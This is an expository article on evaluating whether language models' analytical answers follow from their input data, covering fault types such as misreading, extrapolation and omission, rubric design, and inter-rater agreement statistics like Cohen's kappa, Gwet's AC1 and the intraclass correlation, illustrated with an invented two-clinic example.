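# Judging whether a language model's conclusions follow from the data it was given

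## What it means for an answer to follow from its data

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. Many requests include *input data*, which can be a table, a time series, a document or a set of notes. For example, a hospital manager might paste in a table of missed appointments and ask what it shows, or an engineer might do the same with a log from a temperature sensor. An *analytical answer* is a reply that states what the input data show, rather than one the model recalls from general knowledge, such as the boiling point of water.

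The *validity* of an analytical answer is the degree to which its conclusions follow from the input data, whether or not they are true. One way to measure validity is to have people who know the subject read the answer alongside the data and grade it against a *rubric*, a set of written criteria and score levels.

In an invented example, two clinics start sending patients reminder messages. Their manager gives a language model these records and asks what they show about the reminders.

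| | Missed appointments per 1,000, before reminders | Missed appointments per 1,000, after reminders | Other changes in the same month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 120 | 90 | Began evening hours |
| Clinic B | 80 | 82 | None recorded |

A valid answer would be "Missed appointments fell by a quarter at Clinic A and hardly changed at Clinic B. Clinic A began evening hours in the same month, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the fall there, if any, came from the reminders." The manager may find this disappointing, but the records don't support a stronger conclusion.

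### Validity, truth, usefulness and fluency

Suppose the model had replied that reminders reduce missed appointments, which is probably true. *Behavioural economic interventions to reduce health care appointment non-attendance* (Werner, Alsuhaibani and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 61 studies, 56 of which assessed reminders, and found significant evidence that reminders by text message, telephone or mail work across various settings. Forty-one of the 61 were randomised controlled studies, which can separate the effect of a reminder from the effect of whatever else changed at the time. The two clinics' records can't separate these effects, so a rater who believes the claim because of this literature still has to mark it as unsupported by the records.

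A valid answer can also be false. If a clerk at Clinic A had typed 90 where the true figure was 109, the valid answer above would be false because of the clerk's error.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple test for support. A source P supports a statement if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement once "According to P" is added in front of it. A listener would accept "According to the clinics' records, missed appointments fell at Clinic A" but not "According to the clinics' records, reminders reduce missed appointments." The source can be a text or a table, and Rashkin and colleagues treat its correctness as a separate matter.

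A claim that does not follow from the data may still be true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims that the data contradicts from claims that it merely does not support. In its notation, R ⊨ c means that the reference material R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. R ⊭ c means only that R does not support c, so R may contradict the claim or have no bearing on it. Under the paper's "reference faithfulness" criterion, an answer fails if it contains any claim that R does not support. Under "factual correctness", it fails only if R contradicts one of its claims or if some specific, checkable claim in it is untrue. Both criteria pass a correct answer with nothing added, and both fail a wrong answer or a correct one with a false detail added. They differ on a correct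 answer with a true detail that R lacks, which fails for faithfulness but passes for factual correctness.

Valjakka and colleagues studied general-knowledge questions with short model answers, where R is little more than an answer key and penalizing a true elaboration makes no sense. They accept that faithfulness is often the right target when the task is to report on supplied evidence, which is the task in analytical answers. The manager wants to know what her records show. If an answer presents a true remark from elsewhere as a finding from those records, she will misjudge how good her evidence is.

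Some evaluations of answers built from tables check whether each statement is true, even if it doesn't follow from the data. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had annotators check computer-written basketball reports and mark anything untrue, whether or not the system had been given the relevant facts. If a system with no fixture list correctly guessed that the Phoenix Suns would next play away in Boston, the sentence counted as correct. Thomson and Reiter thought this approach was closer to what users want and easier for annotators who already know the sport. It is reasonable for match reports but suits analysis less well, because a lucky guess earns full marks and gives no reason to trust the next answer.

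A correct final answer can also hide bad reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers judge the intermediate steps that models write out, cites a mathematics benchmark in which invalid reasoning with a correct final answer reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

An answer can also be valid without being useful. "Clinic B recorded 82 missed appointments per 1,000" is valid but almost no help to a manager who asked about reminders. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists assessed a system's answers about papers they had written themselves. One wanted to know how diffractive optics are made, but the system described their properties and applications. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked."

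A sentence's fluency doesn't determine whether it reports a table correctly. Fluency matters only when the wording is so unclear that nobody can check the claim. To deal with this, Rashkin and colleagues showed annotators the output alone, asked whether they could understand it, and only then showed them the source. They found this order crucial. Readers who can see the source tend to use it to make sense of an ambiguous sentence without noticing.

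### The four faults

An *outright misreading* is an answer whose central statement contradicts the input data, such as "Missed appointments rose at Clinic A" when the table shows no rise. Many studies call this misinterpretation. A reader needs only the table to detect it.

A *partial misreading* gets some statements about the input data right and at least one wrong. "Missed appointments fell at both clinics" is right about Clinic A and wrong about Clinic B. How serious the error is depends on the question. If the manager had asked only about Clinic B, the same sentence would be an outright misreading, because its central statement would be wrong. Labels vary here too. Martin-Boyle and colleagues list "misinterpretation" as one form of partly incorrect answer, alongside answers with the right general idea and wrong details.

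In an *illogical extrapolation*, the answer reports the data correctly but draws a conclusion that does not follow from them. For example, "Reminders will cut missed appointments by a quarter anywhere" is based on a real figure, the fall at Clinic A, but it attributes the whole fall to the reminders and extends the result to every clinic, even though Clinic B is a counterexample. Extending the result to every clinic is overgeneralisation, which researchers can measure by comparing the scope of a conclusion with the scope of its data.

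An *omission* leaves out relevant input data, so that the answer misleads or is incomplete even if each statement in it is correct. For example, "At Clinic A, missed appointments fell by a quarter after reminders began" is correct, but it leaves out Clinic B and so gives the manager the wrong impression. "Missed appointments fell by a quarter where reminders were tried" also gives only Clinic A's figure, but a literal-minded rater could call it false, not just incomplete, because Clinic B tried reminders too.

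An answer can fail to follow from its data because of what it omits, although this would not be a failure in formal logic. A logician calls a conclusion valid if it cannot be false while the premises are true. By that standard, the fall at Clinic A follows from the table, whatever the answer leaves out about Clinic B. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, explain why this standard is too weak for checking what people will read. "Tariffs for France will go up 10%" logically entails "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%", but most readers take the second sentence to mean that other countries may face a rise, which the first does not support. Because readers make such inferences predictably, a rater has to consider what an answer will lead them to believe as well as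 what it states.

Researchers disagree about whether omission should have its own label. Rashkin and colleagues put missing context, misleading wording and slightly altered details into a single class, "not fully attributable". Martin-Boyle and colleagues judge correctness and completeness separately, so an answer can be correct but incomplete, or incorrect but complete. They do this because incorrect answers need checking and correction, while incomplete ones need prompts or search methods that draw out the missing detail. They also tried "misleading" as a label but dropped it because almost any error can mislead.

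### A borderline case

A model might answer, "Missed appointments fell at Clinic A, so reminders worked." One rater codes this as illogical extrapolation because the fall is reported correctly but the conclusion about its cause does not follow. Another codes it as omission because the answer omits the evening hours that might explain the fall.

Repairing one fault at a time shows that both raters have a point. Restoring the missing fact gives "Missed appointments fell at Clinic A, which also began evening hours, so reminders worked." The conclusion still does not follow. Removing the conclusion from the original instead gives "Missed appointments fell at Clinic A after reminders began." This no longer states the bad inference, but a reader who doesn't know about the evening hours will probably make it anyway. The original answer has both faults, so a rubric that allows only one label per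 answer forces raters to choose arbitrarily. They may then disagree about the label even though they agree that the answer is bad. Martin-Boyle and colleagues avoid this problem by applying every code that fits.

The same puzzle appeared in human writing long before language models produced it. Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015), in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, classified "spin", meaning ways of reporting, deliberate or not, that make a treatment look better than the results justify. They found spin in 107 of 128 medical abstracts. Their class "misleading reporting" resembles omission. Illogical extrapolation corresponds to two other classes, "inadequate interpretation", which includes unwarranted claims of cause, and "inadequate extrapolation" to other populations, treatments or outcomes. One abstract stated that an anti-smoking programme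 "was effective", although the study had not adjusted for major confounding variables, the other differences that might explain the result. Lazarus and colleagues classify this as misleading reporting because the abstract fails to consider limitations. But "effective" is also on their list of words that signal a causal claim, so the abstract, like the clinic example, also fits under inadequate interpretation.

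### What raters have to settle first

The hardest question to settle is whether raters may use background knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to add no assumptions beyond what the text conveys, but one of their examples shows how difficult this can be. A source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the output gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the statement a rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy.

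In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) call a sentence "Out-Dependent" if the document alone does not imply it but the document together with outside knowledge does. In their example, an article mentions only Jack Nicklaus's six green jackets, and the summary says the golfer won the Masters Tournament six times. A rater would call that sentence supported only if they knew that Masters winners receive a green jacket. About 9% of the sentences in the model-written summaries they examined were Out-Dependent, which is more than enough to affect a comparison between models if raters handle them differently. "Reminders reduce missed appointments" would also be Out-Dependent, since published research supports it. Ding and colleagues call a sentence "Fabricated" if neither the document nor outside knowledge supports it, and "Contradicting" if it conflicts with the document.

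A complete ban on background knowledge would not work for analytical answers. Even the valid answer about the clinics depends on some, because the table doesn't state that evening hours help people keep appointments, and a rater has to know that they might. A workable rule lets raters use what they know to interpret the data and spot rival explanations, but not to supply missing evidence.

Raters also have to agree on which data are relevant, because leaving out irrelevant data is not an error. If the manager had asked only how attendance changed at Clinic A, the answer would not need to mention Clinic B. Specialists may consider details relevant that others do not. In one case from Martin-Boyle and colleagues, an answer correctly named the four measurements used to characterise a set of microphones but left out the calibration settings and test conditions. The experts considered the description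 inaccurate without them. Raters also need to know exactly what the model received. The system in that study searched the papers and passed selected sentences to the model, so an author who knows the whole paper may blame the model for ignoring a table it never received.

The remaining decision is whether to judge the answer as a whole or claim by claim. If the data support "Missed appointments fell at both clinics" for only one clinic, the answer fails as a whole but scores one out of two when split into claims. Rashkin and colleagues judged whole outputs and failed any that had an unsupported part. This method is simple and strict, but it does not show which part is unsupported. Judging claim by claim does show this, but it can miss errors in how claims relate to each other. In an example from Thomson and Reiter, a report on a Memphis Grizzlies game gives the points scored by Marc Gasol,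 a Grizzlies player, and continues "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". The number is correct, but in context the sentence wrongly implies that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, when he played for the other team.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this weakness in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They broke 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events and had a language model retell the events in a false order, so that each event stayed true but the implied causes changed. They then scored automatic checkers on telling the accurate summaries from the altered ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A checker that splits a text into single facts and verifies each one scored 50.5. The same underlying model, GPT-4o mini, scored 64.2 when it judged the whole text at once, which is still poor. Splitting an analytical answer into separate claims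 can hide errors in the same way. If "Missed appointments fell at Clinic A, so reminders worked" is split into two claims, the "so" is lost, and with it the inference that the rater was supposed to judge.

### Faithfulness, groundedness and hallucination

The division into four faults is one of several in use, and the related terms overlap. *Faithfulness* usually means consistency with the supplied source, which makes it the closest term to validity, although Lee and Hockenmaier point out that some researchers use it for whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reached its answer. Lee and Hockenmaier use *groundedness* for agreement with the supplied information and *validity* for whether a step of reasoning follows from earlier steps. They would call a misreading a failure of groundedness and an illogical extrapolation a failure of validity, whereas validity in the wider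 sense covers both.

*Hallucination* is the least precisely defined of the three. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which diverge from the prompt or the supplied context, and describes the field as still working out its categories. *HalluLens* (2025) restricts the word to inconsistency with the user's input or the model's training data, so a false statement that the model learned from its training data is not a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues recount that older work on summarising distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add to it. Misreadings are intrinsic, and many illogical extrapolations are extrinsic. Omissions fit neither category, because an answer that leaves out Clinic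 B doesn't contradict the records or add to them. A model could therefore have a hallucination rate of zero by this definition and still give the manager a misleading account of her clinics.

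## How validity scales are built and how agreement is calculated

A rater reads an answer alongside its data, then records a judgement in a fixed form. The form determines what a study can report, such as an average score, a count of misreadings or a list of errors, and which statistic can measure agreement between raters.

### Four forms of score

A single ordered scale gives each answer one grade. In *ChatGPT for diabetes education*, five endocrinologists graded ten of ChatGPT's answers in several respects, using a four-point scale of this kind for content. A 4 means "completely correct", a 3 means "correct but insufficient", and a 2 means a mix of correct and incorrect information. Such grades are quick to give and easy to average, but the average alone doesn't show what went wrong.

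Researchers can score each criterion on a separate scale instead of giving one overall score. In *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy* (Güvercin, Koçak and Aytekin, 2026), nine medical experts scored answers to 20 questions from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The mean was 9.4 for understandability and 4.5 for citing sources, a gap that an overall score would have hidden. Separate scales can also distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. In *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (2024), raters scored errors in important interpretations of the data on one five-point scale and errors in unimportant interpretations on another. However, an answer that leaves out every important interpretation has no errors in important interpretations, so raters also need a separate question about omissions.

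A checklist is a series of yes/no questions. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) applies one to explanations that language models write about data from personal sensors. In one case, a model explaining an unusual night's sleep separated its observations from its interpretations, as instructed, but then offered causes that the data did not establish. The items marked against it included unsupported cause, association treated as cause, speculative mechanism, overstated certainty and overgeneralised conclusion. These items overlap, so a single bad inference can be marked under several of them, making the answer look worse than it is.

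A checklist also affects what raters notice. Martin-Boyle and colleagues first let ten scientists comment freely on answers about their own papers, and only one reported invented citation details. When the scientists then worked through a list of questions about possible errors, eight did. Raters without a list may therefore report few errors only because they did not think to look for them.

The most detailed form labels each error. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compared models' long answers with experts' answers and labelled every difference. An omission was something in the experts' answer that the model left out. A distortion misinterpreted the source paper, and a hallucination had no basis in it. The fourth label covered correct information from the source paper that the experts had left out.

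The same answers can look quite different when rated as whole reports and when checked for individual errors. *Automated generation of echocardiography reports using artificial intelligence* describes 21 heart-scan reports that ChatGPT wrote from supplied measurements. On a scale for whole reports, 18 were rated "fully acceptable" and none "not acceptable". ChatGPT misinterpreted 16 of 299 individual measurements. These results are compatible because a report needed only six of eight points to be fully acceptable, so it could contain an error.

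### Kind and severity on one scale

It is tempting to arrange the faults themselves into a scale:

1. Misreading
2. Illogical extrapolation
3. Omission
4. Valid

Misreading, extrapolation and omission are different kinds of fault, and each can be trivial or serious. This scale looks reasonable because misreading the data seems worse than leaving some out, but a trivial misreading matters less than a serious omission.

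Suppose a note under the two clinics' table says that Clinic A stopped counting patients without a phone number in the month reminders began. That change alone might explain the fall in missed appointments there. An answer that reports the fall but omits the note could lead the manager to spend money on a scheme that does nothing. It still scores 3, while an answer that gives Clinic B's later figure as 83 instead of 82 scores 1, even though that error would not mislead anyone about anything important.

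The published scale for diabetes answers has the same weakness. It ranks "correct but insufficient" above any mixture of correct and incorrect information, so an answer that leaves out a vital warning ranks higher than one that gets a date wrong.

*Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* gives some evidence that this happens in practice. Two experts checked a sample of summaries that a model had written from interview transcripts, and graded inaccuracies and omissions separately as minor or moderate. They found minor inaccuracies in 5.6% of the summaries and moderate inaccuracies in 1.0%, compared with minor omissions in 1.0% and moderate omissions in 0.8%. Omissions were rarer, but a larger share of them were moderate. The numbers are small, but they don't support a scale that treats every omission as milder than every inaccuracy.

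Averages from a mixed scale are also hard to interpret. A model whose answers are all illogical extrapolations has a mean of 2, and so does a model whose answers are half misreadings and half omissions, although the two models would need quite different repairs.

An answer that is both an extrapolation and an omission, such as "Missed appointments fell at Clinic A, so reminders worked", has no clear place on the scale. A rule that raters must assign the lowest applicable score would give it a 2, but that score would not record the omission. Without such a rule, one rater may choose 2 and another 3.

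### Two schemes for grading extracted data

Researchers have faced these problems in checking *data extraction*, the stage of a literature review at which reviewers copy facts from each paper into a table. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction in systematic reviews*, asked the model 22 questions about each of 11 papers on preventing falls, in two separate sessions, which gave 484 answers. They compared these with data that two human reviewers had agreed on, and put each answer into one of five preset categories:

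1. Completely correct, with only relevant information
2. Satisfactory, with all the relevant information and some surplus
3. Lacking some of the relevant information
4. Missing all of the relevant information
5. False data

They placed 447 answers (92.4%) in the top two categories, 25 (5.2%) in the last, and the other 12 in the two categories for missing information. This met the thresholds they had set in advance for using the model as a second reviewer.

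These categories suit a table of facts better than an analysis. An answer that gets the question right keeps its grade even if it adds false information. For example, "Clinic B recorded 82 missed appointments per 1,000 because its staff were unhelpful" would be a satisfactory answer to a question about the rate, even if the reason given were false. The order of the categories also mixes the kind of error with its severity, so an answer with nine correct figures and one false one ranks below an answer with no information. This makes some sense for a literature review, because a blank cell prompts someone to look again and a false figure may not. But a manager who wants to understand her records would probably prefer the answer with nine correct figures.

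In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) at the UK Health Security Agency checked 173 items that a model had extracted from 24 articles. They judged what type of error each item contained and whether it was acceptable. An error was acceptable if a human reviewer might reasonably have made it and it did not affect how a reader would interpret the study.

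| Type of result | Share of items | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 42% | Always |
| Minor error | 28% | If a human might make the same mistake |
| Major error | 21% | Never |
| Missing data | 4.6% | Not if a human could have found the data in the article |
| Not stated in the article | 3.5% | If the model inferred the right answer or reported the gap |
| Hallucination | 1.2% | Never |

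Only 42% of the items were accurate, but the second question showed that 68% were acceptable. The difference was largest for the outcomes each study measured, where the model was fully accurate for 1 of 24 articles and acceptable for 12. The 68% is the figure needed to decide whether to use the model, although improving it requires knowing the types of error.

Even so, the scheme doesn't completely separate kind from severity, because its list of types includes "major" and "minor". A minor error can be a slight misstatement or a small omission, so the 28% figure doesn't show how many there were of each. Each item also gets only one type. The scheme would separate kind from severity more fully if raters marked every kind of fault that applies and then graded how serious each one is.

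### Cohen's kappa

Whatever form the scale takes, at least two raters should grade the same answers independently, so that researchers can check whether the grades depend on who gave them. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers that both raters labeled the same way. But it includes agreement by chance, which is more likely when the raters use one label most of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Suppose two raters label 100 answers as valid or invalid, with these results:

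| | Rater B: valid | Rater B: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: valid | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: invalid | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 answers, so observed agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random but still called 90% of answers valid. Both would say "valid" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and "invalid" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82.

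The raters did better than chance by 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. Perfect raters would have done better by 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. Kappa is the first amount divided by the second:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

Now suppose both raters call the same 45 answers valid and the same 45 invalid, but disagree on the other 10, with each rater calling 5 of those valid. Observed agreement is again 0.90. Each rater uses each label half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

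Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. Many researchers describe values between 0 and 1 using the bands of Landis and Koch, in which 0.44 is "moderate" and 0.80 is "substantial". Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that these bands come from behavioural science and have no special authority for evaluating AI. He surveyed 55 papers on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement.

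### When most answers are valid

The drop from 0.80 to 0.44 reflects a real difference between the two sets, even though the raters agree on 90 answers in each. In the balanced set, at least one rater calls 55 answers invalid, and both do so for 45 of them. In the mostly valid set, they agree on only 5 of 15 such answers. If the study is meant to find faulty answers, the second pair of raters is much less dependable, and the raw agreement of 90% does not show this.

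The kappa estimate is also less certain when faults are rare. By the usual approximate formula, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92 in the balanced set and from about 0.12 to 0.77 in the mostly valid set. With so few answers called invalid, a few different decisions could have changed the result. Researchers can add answers they suspect are faulty, but this also changes the agreement expected by chance, so the new kappa doesn't apply to the original mix.

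Kappa can be uninformative when almost every answer is valid. If one rater calls all 100 answers valid and the other calls 95 valid, observed agreement is 0.95. Chance agreement is also 1 × 0.95 = 0.95, so kappa is 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses language models to process social media comments about harms from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 for this reason. Most items were correct, and in some subsets one of the two annotators marked every item as correct.

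Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the *kappa paradox*. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the objection that kappa's chance term treats raters as if they were always guessing. Two experts may call most answers valid because they have correctly recognised that most are valid, but this does not raise their kappa.

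*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two labels, chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that the raters call valid. This is at most 0.5, and it shrinks as one label becomes more common. In the mostly valid set, q is 0.9, so chance agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.88. The table compares this with the balanced set and with a set in which the raters never agree that an answer is invalid.

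| Set of 100 answers | Both valid | Both invalid | Split evenly | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mostly valid | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| No shared "invalid" | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

Using AC1 alone is risky, as the bottom row shows. The raters did not agree on a single faulty answer, yet AC1 is higher than in either of the other sets. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reports the same pattern: when raters agree on only one of the two labels, kappa is negative and AC1 is close to raw agreement.

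AC1 is not always the right choice for validity ratings, where the rare label is usually the one of interest, although Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) conclude in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* that it might always be appropriate. In their study, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. (AC1 can exceed 84% here because it counts agreement between pairs of evaluators, which was about 89%.) One evaluator found no community trials, another found four and the third found six. The low kappa is therefore more informative than the high AC1 about whether these evaluators could identify community trials, but its confidence interval ran from −1 to 1, so it is not conclusive either.

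A study in which most answers are valid should publish the full table of both raters' labels, so that readers can calculate any agreement statistic they need. If the study reports AC1, readers should not judge the value by the Landis–Koch bands, which *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls inappropriate for AC1. The paper also warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

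### Ordered scales, more raters and more labels

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as much against the raters as a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* gives each disagreement a cost that depends on its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed cost / cost expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty for a disagreement is the number of steps between the two scores. With quadratic weights, it is that number squared, so a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson's disease tasks* uses quadratic weights for two specialists' scores. It also reports how often the specialists gave the same score and how often their scores were within one point of each other. Most readers will find these figures easier to interpret.

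Weighting disagreements by distance makes sense only if the steps on the scale mean something, and they don't when the categories are kinds of fault. Suppose two raters label 100 answers as misreading, extrapolation, omission or valid. They agree on 20 answers in each category. On the other 20, one rater chooses misreading and the other omission, with each rater choosing misreading ten times. If the scale runs misreading, extrapolation, omission, valid, these disagreements are two steps wide and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.68. If extrapolation is moved to the bottom of the scale, they are one step wide and weighted kappa rises to 0.90, even though the raters' labels are the same. Researchers should use ordinary kappa for labels like these, which is 0.73 in either order.

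Gwet's measure also has a weighted version, AC2, which Jensen and colleagues used with quadratic weights because they expected the paradox to make kappa unreliable. The answers from their two sessions fell into the same category 94.1% of the time, with an AC2 of 0.93. For questions about information that the paper did not report, agreement fell to 77.2% and AC2 to 0.43. These figures compare two separate sets of answers from the model, so they reflect changes in its output as well as any inconsistency in the grading.

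Cohen's kappa works for exactly two raters who both label every answer. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to larger panels, as long as each answer gets the same number of ratings. *Krippendorff's alpha* handles any number of raters and allows missing ratings, which is useful when each expert has time for only part of the material. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

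Researchers choose how to measure disagreement. For unordered labels, disagreement is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they differ. For scores, it can grow with the distance between them, as in weighted kappa. With two raters, two labels and no missing ratings, alpha and kappa are almost the same. In the mostly valid set, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444. Like kappa, alpha therefore falls when one label dominates.

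None of these measures, in its usual form, lets a rater give an answer two labels. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories*, solve this by treating each label as a separate yes/no decision. They calculate observed and chance agreement for every label, add up the amounts by which observed agreement exceeds chance, and divide by the sum of the largest possible amounts:

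kappa = Σ(observed − chance) / Σ(1 − chance)

Suppose one rater marks "so reminders worked" as an extrapolation and another marks it as both an extrapolation and an omission. If each rater could choose only one label, the second might have chosen omission, and the two would have disagreed completely. When raters judge each label separately, these two agree that there is an extrapolation and no misreading, and disagree only about the omission. Researchers can also weight the labels so that, for example, a disagreement about a misreading counts more than one about an omission.

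### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, many studies report the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from random error. If A is the variance due to the answers and E is everything else, the ICC for one rater is

r = A / (A + E)

When k raters grade each answer and researchers average their scores, the raters' individual errors partly cancel out. E shrinks to E/k and A stays the same, so the ICC of the mean is A / (A + E/k). Writing this in terms of r gives the *Spearman–Brown formula*:

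ICC of the mean of k raters = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 raters score the reasoning in 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, each of which came with all the information needed to solve it. The ICC for one rater was 0.366. For the mean of all 15, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 15 × 0.366 / (1 + 14 × 0.366) ≈ 0.90, which matches the reported 0.897. For three raters, it gives 0.63, compared with a reported average of 0.608 across every possible group of three.

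The same ratings can therefore yield an ICC that looks poor or excellent. Marcoci and colleagues explain that which ICC to report depends on how people will use the rubric. If one person will grade each report, the relevant figure is 0.366, even if 15 people took part in the study. The higher figure applies only if users will also average 15 scores.

They also raised the ICC by dropping one of the rubric's eight criteria, effective use of visual information, which raters had applied inconsistently. This raised the ICC for three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters to six.

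Studies also have to state whether their ICC measures consistency or absolute agreement. If one rater always scores two points below another, their scores are perfectly consistent because the gaps between answers are the same, but their absolute agreement is lower. The difference matters when answers are judged against a fixed pass mark. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists six common versions of the ICC, so readers can't tell from "ICC = 0.8" alone which version a study used.

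Like kappa, the ICC falls when the items being rated differ little. In the study of vaccine answers by Güvercin and colleagues, the experts agreed that the answers were easy to understand, and 81.7% of their understandability scores were 9 or 10. Because the answers differed so little, the ICC for these scores was 0.006, which on its own would suggest almost pure noise. AC2 for the same scores was 0.702.

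For citing sources, the pattern was reversed, with an ICC of 0.582 and an AC2 of −0.005. Güvercin and colleagues attribute this to the wide variation in those scores. The difference also arises partly because 0.582 is the ICC for the mean of nine experts. Reversing the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.13 for a single expert, so individual experts agreed very little and only their average was moderately reliable.

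### Raters who agree and are wrong

These statistics compare raters only with each other, so they can't show whether the raters used the data. Two raters might mark "Reminders reduce missed appointments" as valid because they know it to be true, rather than because the clinics' records support it. If they judge every answer this way, they can reach a kappa of 1 while ignoring the rubric's central instruction. More generally, James points out that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material.

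Shared ignorance has the same effect. The evaluators in the study by Zec and colleagues also classified each trial's design, with an AC1 of 0.78. Zec and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators agreed partly because they lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from the standard one.

The material given to the raters may also be at fault. Caban warns that raters who all see the same distorted material can agree perfectly about it. If researchers give both raters a copy of the clinics' table without the column for other changes, neither can notice that an answer omits the evening hours.

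An agreed reference answer can also be wrong. Jensen and colleagues and Simmons and colleagues both graded the model against data that human reviewers had extracted earlier. If those reviewers missed a figure that the model found, a strict comparison would count the model's answer as an error. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* includes a label for correct information missing from the experts' answers, but someone has to check the original paper to apply it.

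Researchers can check whether raters are applying a rubric correctly by mixing in answers with planted faults and calculating kappa between each rater's judgments and the known faults.

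## Studies in which experts grade whole answers

In many studies, subject experts read a model's complete answer alongside the data, or a description of it, and score the answer. An early example is *Is GPT-4 a Good Data Analyst?* (2023), in which Cheng, Li and Bing had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, extract data from databases, draw charts and write up what the charts showed. They scored the written analyses for correctness, alignment with the question, complexity and fluency, and found GPT-4's performance comparable to professional analysts' performance. Misreading the data can lower the correctness score, but none of the four scores specifically covers data that an analysis leaves out.

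Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. But researchers still run this kind of study, and the faults they can find depend on what they ask their raters.

### Accuracy and completeness as separate questions

A continuous glucose monitor is a sensor under the skin that measures glucose every 5 to 15 minutes. Many patients find charts of these readings hard to interpret, so *A case study on using a large language model* (Healey, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could summarise the readings. The researchers used a simulator to generate 14 days of readings for each of ten cases of type 1 diabetes, ranging from good to poor glucose control. GPT-4 received the readings as a data file and could write and run code to analyse them.

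Healey and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for ten standard statistics about each case. It calculated nine of them correctly in every case. It got the tenth, the share of time above 180 mg/dL, wrong in four cases because it left out the time above 250. The prompt had called the range above 180 "level 1", which in recent guidelines means 181 to 250, so the prompt's wording probably caused the error.

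GPT-4 then wrote five short summaries of each case, covering data quality, high glucose, low glucose, variability and the main clinical concern. Two clinicians graded them independently. Before reading the summaries, each clinician looked at a standard chart report of the patient's data and wrote their own description of it, so GPT-4's wording could not influence their first impression. They then answered yes/no questions about each summary:

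- Accuracy: is every part of it true, judging by the chart report?
- Completeness: is anything crucial missing?
- Safety: does it put the patient at risk, explicitly or implicitly?
- Suitability: would you tell the patient this, and does it help you analyse the data?

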